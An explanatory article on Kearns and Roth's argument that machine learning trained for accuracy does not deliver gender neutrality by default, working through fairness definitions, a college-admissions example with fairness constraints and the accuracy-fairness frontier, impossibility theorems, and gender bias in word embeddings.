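# Why machine learning does not deliver gender neutrality by default: the argument of Kearns and Roth

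## What Kearns and Roth claim

Machine learning derives a decision rule from records of past cases instead of having a person write the rule by hand. Lenders use such rules to decide on loans, employers to sort résumés, and judges to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and journalists have found that a number of these rules treat men and women, or Black and white people, differently, often to the surprise of those who deployed them. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, offered an explanation in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), a book for general readers. They argue that the designer tells a learning algorithm to predict accurately, without mentioning gender, so we can't count on the resulting rule to be neutral between men and women.

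Readers can take this to mean that accuracy does not guarantee gender neutrality, or they can take from it the much bolder claim that accuracy tends to destroy neutrality. Telling the two claims apart requires some knowledge of how the learning works.

### Learning from past cases

In a 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, Kearns explained the procedure with mortgage lending. A lender has files on past borrowers. Each file contains x, everything the lender knows about the applicant (income, time in the current job, perhaps social media activity bought from another company), and y, whether the applicant repaid. These pairs are the training data. Computer scientists call the method supervised learning because every past case includes the right answer.

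The designer then chooses a class of possible models, H. A model h is any rule that takes x and returns a prediction of y. H might contain every straight line that could divide good risks from bad on a chart of income against debt, or every setting of the millions of adjustable numbers in a neural network, which is a very large and flexible formula.

Next comes the objective, the quantity that the algorithm has to make as small or as large as possible. Kearns said that it nearly always concerns predictive accuracy. For n past applicants, the usual choice is the share of wrong predictions:

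error(h) = (number of applicants i for whom h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

Each mistake adds the same amount to this total, whether the model predicts default for someone who repaid or repayment for someone who defaulted. The formula does not include the applicant's gender, except perhaps as an entry in x.

The computer then searches H for the model with the lowest error. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Ethical Algorithm Quotes*, Kearns and Roth compare a common search method, gradient descent, to walking down the steepest path to the bottom of a valley. The computer repeatedly makes small changes to the model's numbers in whichever direction reduces error fastest. The lender deploys the resulting model.

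The designer fully understands the short search procedure but may understand very little of the model it produces, which may be enormous. Kearns imagined asking a designer whether a particular applicant would get a loan. If a person had written the rule, the designer could point to the line of code that decides the case. With a learned model, the designer has to run it to find out. The same is true of whether the model turns down creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another.

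### The claim in the authors' words

SoBrief's summary of *The Ethical Algorithm* attributes to the book the statement that algorithms "won't give you things like gender neutrality 'for free'" when nobody explicitly asked for them, but it gives no page or chapter. Kearns said nearly the same thing in the Carnegie Council talk, where the wording is certain. He told the audience that whoever picks an objective such as error should "never expect to get for free anything that you didn't explicitly state" in it, and should not expect the model to avoid any behaviour they did not rule out.

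His reason was that if "some little corner of the model space" offers even an infinitesimal reduction in error by violating a social norm, the search will end up there. Kearns gave the same explanation several times in these months, but the size of the gain varied. At a public conversation in Washington, transcribed as Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), the gain was again infinitesimal and came with huge racial disparities. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the university's business school, it was a small fraction of a percent. On a podcast, Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), it was one percent, and the algorithm would take it "because you didn't tell it otherwise".

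Most of these illustrations concern race. The logic also applies to gender, because it requires only that the objective leave out some property. Some of the supporting facts, such as those about group size, apply less easily.

Kearns and Roth argue that algorithms can discriminate without anyone intending it. In *To Improve Algorithms, Embed Human Principles Into Code*, an excerpt adapted from the book's introduction, they answer "a resounding no" to the question of whether incompetent developers or "evil programmers" are to blame. They say that highly trained engineers build the most influential algorithms and carefully apply well-understood principles. They attribute the problem to the principles themselves, especially those of machine learning. Kearns told Knowledge at Wharton that unfairness arises "by omission".

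Roth concluded from this at the Brookings event that a malicious engineer would in some ways be easier to deal with, because regulators already know how to handle malfeasance. An engineer who minimised error on a large data set, as textbooks recommend, has done nothing that existing rules would single out. It also follows that hiring conscientious engineers will not be enough. They have to know that the standard method does not address gender neutrality, and do something about it.

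### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Training assures only that the model does well on its objective.
2. Gender neutrality is not in the objective, and doing well on the objective does not imply it.
3. The search takes any gain in accuracy it can find, however small, even where the gain comes at neutrality's expense.

Kearns and Roth don't usually state the second half of premise 2, but the argument needs it. A property can be missing from the instructions and still follow from them. For example, someone who asks a carpenter for a square table will get four equal sides without mentioning them.

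Kearns and Roth state premise 1 most carefully in *Ethical Algorithm Design*, a 2020 letter to fellow researchers that summarises the book. They write that one can be confident of little about a trained model beyond its good performance on the objective, which is usually a narrow stand-in for overall error or profit. The letter also gives their best explanation of premise 3. Optimising over models with very many adjustable numbers often yields "corner solutions", which are hard to make sense of, and nobody should count on them to have "any property that you didn't explicitly ask for".

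The term comes from optimisation theory, where a corner solution is a best choice that lies at the extreme edge of what is possible. A shopper who always gets more enjoyment per pound from apples than from pears, and cares about nothing else, will buy only apples, however small the difference.

A toy version shows how this bears on gender. Suppose that the available models form a line, and that t, running from 0 to 1, measures how unequally each one treats men and women. Suppose also that each step towards inequality changes the error at a constant rate:

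error(t) = e − εt

If ε is positive, error falls as inequality rises, so the lowest error is at t = 1, the most unequal model available. This holds whether ε is one percent or one millionth, because the objective includes no penalty for inequality. If the designer added a penalty of λt to the error, with λ larger than ε, the best choice would be t = 0. This is roughly what Kearns and Roth have in mind when they propose writing fairness into the algorithm.

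But ε can also be zero or negative. When ε is zero, every model on the line has the same error, so the outcome depends on incidental details of the search. When ε is negative, unequal treatment makes predictions worse, and the search ends at perfect neutrality although nobody requested it. Premise 3 is true in all of these cases, because it describes what the search does if sacrificing neutrality would reduce error, not whether it would.

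Premise 3 is also somewhat idealised. Real searches often stop before they reach the lowest possible error, and they measure error on a limited number of past cases, where a difference of one millionth cannot be distinguished from chance. Kearns's "infinitesimally" is therefore too strong in practice, but his figure of one percent is reasonable, since a lender with tens of thousands of files can detect a difference of that size and would want the improvement.

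### Four meanings of "gender-neutral"

Premise 2 does not define neutrality, and whether the premise is true depends on the definition. Four definitions are in common use. To state them, let A be a person's gender (w or m). Let Y = 1 if the person is in fact qualified, for example because they would repay the loan, and Y = 0 if not. Let Ŷ = 1 if the model's decision is favourable and Ŷ = 0 if not. Some models also produce a score S, the predicted probability that Y = 1.

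A model is *gender-blind* if it does not receive gender as an input, so that for every description x of a person's other features

h(x, w) = h(x, m)

Under this definition, changing only the entry for gender never changes the decision. This is the usual lay idea of neutrality, but Kearns and Roth consider it a poor safeguard. Most demographic attributes are easy to predict from traits that look innocuous, so when an attribute is left out, the recorded features can still carry information about it and act as proxies. They add that hiding the attribute can make matters worse. If the same test score means different things in two groups, a model that cannot distinguish the groups has to treat the score the same way in both.

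*Statistical parity* concerns the decisions themselves:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m)

Statistical parity requires that women and men receive the favourable decision at the same rate. A Cato Institute review quotes the book's example, in which a lender must grant loans to about the same fraction of each of two invented races, Circles and Squares. Kearns and Roth call this a crude constraint. It ignores whether applicants would repay, so a lender could comply by choosing the most creditworthy men and then picking the same proportion of women at random.

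*Equal false rejection rates* bring qualification back in:

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = w) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = m)

The definition of fairness Kearns uses most often requires a model to turn down the same share of qualified women as of qualified men. Roth explained at Brookings that any predictive model will make some harmful mistakes, and that the aim is to keep them from falling disproportionately on one group. The two rates need not match exactly. A designer can allow a gap of one percent, or five, or fifteen, and Kearns calls this tolerance a knob. He acknowledged to Knowledge at Wharton that the definition has a weakness, which is that it guarantees nothing to individuals. A creditworthy woman whom the model turns down is assured only that it turns down creditworthy men at the same rate. The rate is also hard to measure, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have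 repaid.

*Calibration within groups* concerns the score. For every value s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = w) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = m) = s

Among people with a predicted 70 percent chance of being qualified, 70 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men turn out to be qualified, so a score means the same thing for both groups.

A model can satisfy some of these definitions and violate others. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, that 60 of the women and 40 of the men would repay, and that a model lends to exactly those people. It rejects nobody who would repay, so its false rejection rate is zero for both sexes. Its scores are all 0 or 1, and they are perfectly calibrated. But it violates statistical parity, because it lends to 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men.

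The conflicts get worse when models are imperfect, and the best-known case comes from criminal justice. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. As Roth recounted to Knowledge at Wharton, ProPublica found that among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had labelled African-Americans high risk much more often than whites. The company replied that the tool was equally well calibrated for both groups. Researchers then proved that a calibrated score cannot also equalise false positive and false negative rates between two groups, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Designers therefore cannot carry out a demand for "neutrality" that does not specify a definition, and Kearns and Roth regard the choice among definitions as a matter for society more than for computer science.

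### The weak reading and the strong reading

The weak reading of the argument is that optimising accuracy does not guarantee gender neutrality. This follows from premises 1 and 2 alone, since training assures only a low error and a low error does not imply neutrality. It requires no knowledge of the data, the model class or how the search tends to behave. A single case in which the most accurate model is not neutral is enough to establish it for a given definition of neutrality. The flawless lender is such a case for statistical parity. Kearns gives one for false rejection rates, a college admissions model whose most accurate dividing line rejects every qualified applicant from the smaller of two groups.

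The argument fits the other two definitions less well. A designer can make a model gender-blind by deleting a column from the data, whatever the objective. If the column stays in, the model will use it wherever it improves prediction. Calibration is the doubtful case, because poor calibration is a source of error that a thorough search for low error tends to remove. The letter's claim that one cannot expect "any" property one did not ask for is therefore too strong. It is safer to say that one gets the unrequested properties that low error implies, with no assurance about the rest.

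The strong reading is that optimising accuracy will usually produce a model that is not gender-neutral. Premises 1 to 3 do not establish this. It takes a further premise about the world:

4. In the usual run of data sets and model classes, some model that is not neutral is more accurate than every neutral one.

In the toy version, this is the assumption that ε is normally positive.

Kearns and Roth's wording varies between the two readings. In one passage on Goodreads, algorithms that optimise solely for accuracy "may discriminate against racial or gender groups", which is the weak reading. Kearns made a stronger claim to Knowledge at Wharton, saying that if he does not ask for similar false rejection rates, he will not get them and should expect some disparity. The letter makes a still stronger claim about small groups, that optimising average error "naturally leads to models that disadvantage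 minorities".

Part of the strong reading is trivially true. Two measured false rejection rates would be exactly equal only by coincidence, so some disparity is close to certain, though it might be tiny and might favour women. The strong reading is a substantive claim only if it means that the disparity is usually larger than a sensible tolerance. Kearns and Roth rely on several facts about data and models to support that claim.

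The most obvious reason is that the records may already contain the bias. At Brookings, Kearns gave the example of a police force that stops members of a minority more often and so finds more contraband among them. A model trained on those records will predict more contraband among the minority. Unequal treatment then lowers the measured error, because the algorithm checks its predictions against the same biased records. Roth told Knowledge at Wharton that learning algorithms only look for patterns in the data, and that there is no reason to expect them to remove biases they find there.

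Clean data would not end the matter, because of the way averages work. If p is the share of men in the training data, then

error(h) = p × error among men + (1 − p) × error among women

If a data set has nine men for every woman, a change to the model that reduces the error rate for men by one percentage point lowers the total error even if it raises the rate for women by eight. Kearns and Roth write that whenever one model cannot fit both groups well, it favors the larger group. Gender differs from race here because women are about half of most populations, and in a data set that is half women, the error rates for women and men count equally. The problem therefore matters for gender mainly when one gender dominates the records, as men would among past applicants to a mostly male profession.

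Kearns and Roth also point to the richness of modern models. A neural network has so many possible settings that, if a small gain is available at the expense of some group, one of them will probably capture it. This is in tension with the point about averages, because the larger group is favored only when a single model cannot fit both groups, and a richer class of models makes that less common. Kearns acknowledged this in the admissions example, where a separate dividing line for each group would be both fairer and more accurate. Richness can therefore raise or lower ε, and nobody can tell which without examining the particular case.

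Kearns told the journalist Daniel Akst that if the most accurate model discriminates by race or gender, then it is "a tautology" that removing the discrimination will reduce accuracy. That is correct, at least where no neutral model is equally accurate, because the neutral models are a subset of all the models in H, and the lowest error in a subset cannot be lower than the lowest error in the whole set. But the claim applies only to cases where premise 4 holds, and is not evidence that those cases are common.

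Roth was more cautious than Kearns about trade-offs. At Brookings he conceded that people like the two of them perhaps talk about trade-offs more than they should, since a trade-off is inevitable only when the data are perfect and the objective is what one really wants. He described a commercial health product meant to direct extra care to the sickest patients. Its makers had no data on future health, so they trained it to predict future medical costs. Equally sick African-American patients had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the product passed them over. The unequal model was accurate about costs but wrong about illness. Better data could have made it both more equal and more accurate, though Kearns added that someone would have had to pay for the data.

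## A worked example: college admissions

In the admissions example from *The Ethical Algorithm*, the most accurate rule rejects every qualified member of one group, even though the records do not have the health product's flaw.

### The authors' version

In his Carnegie Council talk, Kearns described a college that knows two things about each applicant: high school grades and a score on the SAT, a standardised test that many American colleges use. The college also knows which of the students it admitted in the past succeeded. It can define success in any way it can measure, such as graduating within five years with a respectable average or donating at least $10 million within twenty years. When the main group of students is plotted by grades and SAT scores, a diagonal line separates the successes from the failures with only a few mistakes.

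Kearns then added a second group, far smaller and slightly better qualified. A diagonal line also separates this group's successes from its failures perfectly, but the line sits lower on the chart because its members have lower SAT scores than equally able students in the main group. Kearns said one possible explanation was that wealthier families pay for preparation courses and repeat attempts at the exam, which raise scores without making anybody better prepared for college. When the college looks for the single line that makes the fewest mistakes across both groups, the small group has too few members to move it. The college therefore ends up with the main group's line, and all the qualified applicants from the small group fall below it.

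The book's version uses only SAT scores and two invented races, Circles and Squares. According to a university course page, CSE 163's *Tradeoff Between Accuracy and Fairness*, there are 16 Circles, of whom 9 succeed, and 8 Squares, of whom 5 succeed. The best single cut-off classifies 17 of the 24 applicants correctly, but it rejects one of the nine successful Circles and all five successful Squares. A lower cut-off admits two of those Squares along with three more Circles who will fail. It classifies 16 applicants correctly, one fewer than before, and reduces the false rejection rate for Squares from 100 percent to 60 percent.

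Kearns and Roth built the example to produce a conflict, so it proves only that such conflicts are possible. It doesn't follow that in more complex, real cases "we can only expect things to be worse", as CSE 163 claims. On real data the trade-off is often small.

Two separate lines would remove the conflict, but many laws forbid a model to take race as an input, and Kearns pointed out that a rule with one line for each race does that. He thinks these laws are a mistake. He would let a model use any data but forbid it to discriminate. *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) gives an extreme case of the harm a ban on using group membership can do. Two-thirds of the people belong to a majority in which everyone with a certain feature succeeds and everyone without it fails. In the minority the pattern is reversed. A rule that uses each person's group makes no mistakes.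 The best rule that ignores it is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority, so the ban harms the minority without helping the majority.

In Scientific American's *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help*, Kearns and Roth also mention gathering more data on the minority as a remedy when a shortage of data causes the disparity. A shortage isn't the cause in the admissions example, since the small group's line is already clear on the chart. The college would need a different kind of information, such as which applicants had paid for coaching.

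### The same conflict in numbers

This version of the example was made for this text and uses gender in place of race. A college has 1,000 applicants, 900 men and 100 women. Their test scores run from 1 to 10, with 90 men and 10 women at each score. Men succeed at the college if they scored 6 or more, and women if they scored 4 or more, so 450 men and 70 women are qualified. The college has to apply the same cut-off to everyone.

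A cut-off of 6 classifies every man correctly. Its only mistake is to reject the 20 qualified women who scored 4 or 5, so its error is 2 percent, the lowest of any single cut-off applied to both sexes. The table compares it with two lower cut-offs and with a rule that sets a separate cut-off for each sex.

| Rule | Error | Qualified men rejected | Qualified women rejected | Men admitted | Women admitted | Unqualified men admitted | Unqualified women admitted |
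|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 6 | 2% | 0% | 28.6% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Cut-off 5 | 10% | 0% | 14.3% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Cut-off 4 | 18% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 6 for men, 4 for women | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Each step down from a cut-off of 6 admits 10 qualified women and 90 men who will fail, a net increase of 80 mistakes. Here ε, which the previous section's toy model used for the accuracy the search gains from unequal treatment, is 16 percentage points. If neutrality means equal false rejection rates, premise 4, that some unequal model beats every neutral one, is true of the cut-offs shared by men and women, but only because of the particular numbers in this example.

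Other numbers would give a different answer. If p is the share of men among the applicants, lowering the cut-off from 6 to 4 changes the error by

0.2 × (2p − 1)

This comes to 16 points when 90 percent of applicants are men and zero when men and women apply in equal numbers. In the equal case, all three cut-offs have an error of 10 percent, so a college that cares only about accuracy could use any of them. If most applicants are women, the most accurate cut-off is 4, which rejects nobody who is qualified. The shifted scores therefore produce a conflict between accuracy and equal false rejection rates only when men outnumber women.

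Men and women have the same spread of scores, so any common cut-off admits the same share of each and satisfies statistical parity. The most accurate gender-blind rule, a cut-off of 6, admits half of the men and half of the women, but it rejects more than a quarter of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. The rule is therefore neutral in its admission rates but not in how often it rejects qualified applicants.

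Cut-off 4 brings both false rejection rates to zero, but it admits 40 percent of the unqualified men and none of the unqualified women. As a result, all of the admitted women will succeed, but only 71 percent of the admitted men will. Separate cut-offs for men and women eliminate both false rejections and false admissions. However, they violate statistical parity by admitting 50 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women, and the rule is no longer gender-blind.

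### Putting a limit on the gap

Kearns's proposal is to keep accuracy as the objective and add a constraint. Let FRR be the false rejection rate and γ the largest gap that the college will tolerate. The learning problem becomes:

minimise error(h) over all models h in H

subject to |FRR(women) − FRR(men)| ≤ γ

If γ is 30 percentage points, a cut-off of 6 already complies, so the constraint changes nothing. If γ is 15 percentage points, the best common cut-off is 5, and if γ is 10, it is 4.

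Anyone can check ten cut-offs by hand, but nobody can check every setting of a neural network. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, show how to solve the problem with ordinary learning algorithms. They turn the constraint into a penalty, so that the algorithm minimises

error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − γ)

The number λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, is the weight given to the gap when it is added to the error. In the college's case, an ordinary mistake adds 1/1,000 to the error. Rejecting one qualified woman also raises the women's false rejection rate by 1/70, which adds λ/70 to the total. If λ is 0.56, that addition equals eight ordinary mistakes, so each such rejection counts as nine. At a score of 4 or 5, rejecting ten qualified women then adds exactly as much to the total as admitting ninety unqualified men. The cut-off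 with the lowest total is 6 when λ is below 0.56 and 4 when it is above.

The designer doesn't know the right λ in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues find it by treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses λ. Suppose the college allows a gap of up to 5 points. While λ is low, the first player picks cut-off 6. This produces a gap of 28.6 points, which is over the limit, so the second player raises λ. Once λ passes 0.56, the first player switches to cut-off 4, which has no gap, and the second player lowers λ again. This process repeats, and the algorithm averages the models chosen along the way. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its choice.

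The college can average the two cut-offs by choosing between them at random for each applicant, using cut-off 6 with a probability of 17.5 percent and cut-off 4 with a probability of 82.5 percent. The gap is then exactly 5 points and the error is 15.2 percent, compared with 18 percent for cut-off 4 alone. Mixing models at random can give a better combination of accuracy and fairness than any single model. However, two applicants with a score of 4 may get different decisions by chance, which the college would find hard to explain to the one it rejected.

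The method needs applicants' gender during training, to measure the gap, but not when deciding on new applicants. It can handle statistical parity and equal error rates, but not calibration, because calibration compares outcomes for a group of people that depends on the model itself.

Small samples also make error rates hard to measure. The college has only 70 qualified women on file. If their true false rejection rate is 14.3 percent, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about four points, so a tolerance of one point would mean very little. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by loosening the constraint slightly during training.

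### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Tightening γ traces out a curve. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, define the frontier as the set of models whose fairness or accuracy cannot improve without worsening the other. On a chart of the college's frontier, with error on the horizontal axis and the gap in false rejection rates on the vertical axis, the ideal model would sit at the bottom left. Cut-off 6 has an error of 2 percent and a gap of 28.6 points, cut-off 5 has an error of 10 percent and a gap of 14.3 points, and cut-off 4 has an error of 18 percent and no gap. These three points lie on a straight line, and lotteries between them fill in the rest of it. Cut-off 7, at 12 percent and 22.9 points, lies above the line. A college that cares only about these two quantities has no reason to use cut-off 7, since cut-off 5 is both more accurate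 and more equal.

Kearns showed his audience plots of this kind for three real data sets, including one on reoffending and one on school performance. He said science has to stop there and policy has to start, because the plots don't determine which point to choose.

In a passage from their book that CSE 163 quotes, Kearns and Roth argue that there is "no escaping" the frontier. Any decision-maker, human or machine, either uses a model that is off the frontier, and so needlessly bad, or uses one on it and thereby commits to a relative weight for error and unfairness. For example, a college admissions office that adopts cut-off 6 without considering gender has in effect decided that turning away a qualified woman is no worse than nine ordinary mistakes. The argument assumes that the chart measures the right two things, but a model that looks needlessly bad on it may serve a third purpose.

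The frontier also depends on which models the college may use. If it may set separate cut-offs, the line shrinks to one point at the bottom left, with no error and no gap. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied the general case in which a rule may use group membership, and proved that for a wide range of fairness measures the frontier consists of separate thresholds for each group on a person's probability of success. For some measures, the best rule can favour people who are less likely to succeed. The frontier's position depends on the population, on what the decision-maker and the applicants stand to gain or lose, and on the measure of fairness, but not on the technique that produced the rule. In one of their examples, a training method produced different thresholds for two groups although it had no access to group membership.

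In discrimination law, a court may ask whether a company could have reached its goal with less inequality. Wilms and Heitz propose the frontier as a benchmark for answering that question. Locating the frontier requires good data, however, and Fallah and colleagues show that limited samples affect the groups unequally.

Changing the measure of fairness can reverse the order in which the rules on the college's chart rank for fairness. If the college may use gender and wants statistical parity, it can start from the separate cut-offs, which make no mistakes but admit 20 percentage points more of the women than of the men. It could close that gap by admitting 180 unqualified men or by rejecting 20 qualified women. Rejecting the women adds far fewer mistakes, so the least-error rule that satisfies parity is cut-off 6 for everyone. That rule is the fairest available under statistical parity, although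 it has the largest gap on the frontier for false rejections.

### Why no rule satisfies every definition

The two proofs that followed the dispute over COMPAS depend on the base rate, the share of a group that actually is qualified or reoffends. In the college example, the base rate is 50 percent for men and 70 percent for women.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider models that give each person a probability. They impose three conditions:

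- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Qualified people receive the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people receive the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a model can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the recorded features allow perfect prediction.

The college's figures are enough to show why. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y that of qualified people, the same for both sexes as the conditions require. Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it. For men and women respectively, this gives

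450x + 450y = 450

30x + 70y = 70

The first equation gives x = 1 − y. Substituting this into the second gives 30(1 − y) = 70(1 − y), which is true only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and many other solutions would exist. Allowing small violations helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can nearly meet the three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

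Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, deals with yes-or-no decisions. In place of calibration she uses predictive parity, which requires that the people who receive a positive prediction turn out positive at the same rate in both groups. In admissions this means that admitted men and admitted women succeed equally often. Her result rests on an equation that holds within any group:

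FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of admitted people who succeed, FPR is the share of unqualified people who are admitted, and FNR is the share of qualified people who are rejected. For men at cut-off 4, p is 0.5, PPV is 0.714 and FNR is zero, so FPR is 0.4, which matches the 40 percent in the table. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

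In the COMPAS data, where a positive prediction means high risk, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate are the same for both groups, the equation implies that the false positive rate is about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, whatever the designers intended.

The equation allows an exception when PPV is exactly 1 in both groups. FPR is then zero for both whatever their base rates, and the false rejection rates can also be equal. A college could achieve this by using separate cut-offs and then rejecting the same fraction of qualified men and qualified women at random. Morgenstern and Roth rule out this exception by requiring rejected people, as well as admitted ones, to be qualified at the same rate in both groups. Only equal base rates or a perfect predictor can satisfy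 this stronger requirement.

The separate cut-offs in the table are consistent with all of this because they produce no errors, and the theorems exempt that case. Like the flawless lender in the previous section, they combine equal error rates with calibrated scores although the base rates differ. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) explains the exemption with a formula for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. The weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and differences in average scores between groups equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a number that reflects the difference in base rates. If the error is zero, there is no unfairness of these kinds. But the sum is a net figure, so large unfairness in one direction can cancel large unfairness in the other.

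Perfect prediction is possible here only because the rule is allowed to use gender. Among applicants who scored 4, all the men will fail and all the women will succeed. The best estimate from the score alone is a 10 percent chance of success, which is correct for the group as a whole but too high for the men and too low for the women. Something similar may happen in practice. Chouldechova mentions initial tests suggesting that a risk tool used by the US federal courts was calibrated by race but not by gender.

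Perfect prediction does not help with statistical parity. Kleinberg and colleagues note that parity in average scores is incompatible with calibration within groups whenever base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits later work with showing that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ. Trivial rules can be exceptions. A college that admitted everyone would satisfy parity and have equal error rates, but it would be wrong about 48 percent of its applicants.

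Real colleges and lenders cannot predict perfectly, so even a rule that applies one standard to everyone can produce different error rates across groups. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine a bank that knows each applicant's exact probability of repaying and lends to anyone for whom it is at least 75 percent. In one group the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and in the other from 50 to 100 percent. The bank turns down about 56 percent of the people in the first group who would have repaid, and about 42 percent of those in the second.

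Philosophers disagree about how much the theorems matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Green and Hu's objection that a conflict between statistical measures does not prove fairness impossible. Hedden holds that fairness requires only one of these measures, calibration within groups, in which case the theorems pose no dilemma. Morgenstern and Roth let the choice of measure depend on how an institution uses the model. If the model makes the decision, its mistakes cause the harm, and they suggest balancing the error rates. If it only informs a person who decides, they would make sure that a prediction means the same thing for both groups. By that standard, a college that admits automatically by cut-off should compare its false rejection rates for men and women, and one that gives an admissions officer estimated chances of success should check that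 those estimates mean the same for both.

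## Word associations and image labels learned from existing data

The college example used numbers chosen to produce a conflict between accuracy and equal treatment. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found related conflicts in two kinds of system trained on real text and photographs: word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, and programs that label what people in a picture are doing. Both kinds of system are now outdated. Models that compute a new representation of a word in every sentence replaced word embeddings, and large language models, which have to choose pronouns themselves and often accept images too, have since taken over much of this work.

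### How a word embedding learns gender

A word embedding gives each word a vector, which is a list of typically 300 numbers. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so other programs can use the embedding as a rough dictionary. For example, a search engine can use it to match a search for "phd student" with a page about a "graduate research assistant".

The numbers come from a prediction exercise. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes a method called skip-gram, in which the computer goes through a large body of text and, at each word, tries to predict the words just before and after it. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the current word is "loves", and the computer should give a high probability to the neighbours "the", "man", "his" and "son". The objective, as *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases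 and their Compositionality* (2013) sets it out, is to make the average log probability of the neighbours as high as possible:

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

Here T is the number of words in the text, and j runs over the positions within a few words of position t. Each word i has a vector v for when it is the current word and a second vector u for when it is a neighbour. The probability of finding word o near word i is

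p(o | i) = exp(u_o · v_i) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_i)

The dot product u · v multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The larger it is, the likelier the model considers the pairing. Comparing "she" and "he" as neighbours of "nurse" cancels the denominator:

log [p(she | nurse) / p(he | nurse)] = (u_she − u_he) · v_nurse

In an invented example, one of the two pronouns appears near "nurse" 100 times, and 80 of these are "she". The best-fitting vectors reproduce this ratio of 4 to 1, so the right-hand side equals log 4, or about 1.39. If "nurse" had no gender association, the right-hand side would be zero and the model would predict both pronouns equally often. The average log probability of the correct pronoun would then fall from −0.50 to −0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50 percent instead of 61 percent.

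In terms of the earlier toy model, ε is positive here because the text is gendered. If the two pronouns appeared equally often near "nurse", the most accurate vector would be neutral between them without anyone asking for it.

### The she-he direction in Google News

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues examined a public embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News. They remarked that one might have hoped for little gender bias because many of the writers were professional journalists.

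Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction, and the dot product of another word's vector with that direction measures how much more closely the word is associated with one pronoun than the other. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. Ten American crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.51) with the embedding's scores. A different embedding, built from web pages with a method called GloVe, ranked the occupations in much the same order.

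The embedding put "nurse" on the female side, which simple word counts would not have done. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers leave out what they expect readers to assume. In an embedding, two words can get similar vectors by appearing among the same other words, even if they rarely appear next to each other.

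The researchers also had a computer search for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do. It scored each pair x and y by the angle between the vectors x − y and she − he, and discarded pairs whose words were too far apart in meaning. Ten crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five workers considered the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen–king and sister–brother, and stereotyped in 29, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

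Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the risk with a hypothetical search for computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University. Two students' web pages are identical except that one has the name John and the other Mary. A search engine that relied on the embedding would rank John's page higher, because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female names.

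### Removing the direction

Their correction changes the finished vectors and leaves the training alone. It has three steps.

1. Find the gender direction g. The computer takes the differences between ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and calculates the single direction that best accounts for them.
2. Neutralise. For every word w that is not gendered by definition, it subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g, then rescales the result to length 1:

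   w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

3. Equalise. It adjusts pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that they differ only along g. "Babysit" is then equally close to both.

The second step requires a list of words that should stay gendered, such as "queen" and "father". The researchers picked 218 by hand using dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449.

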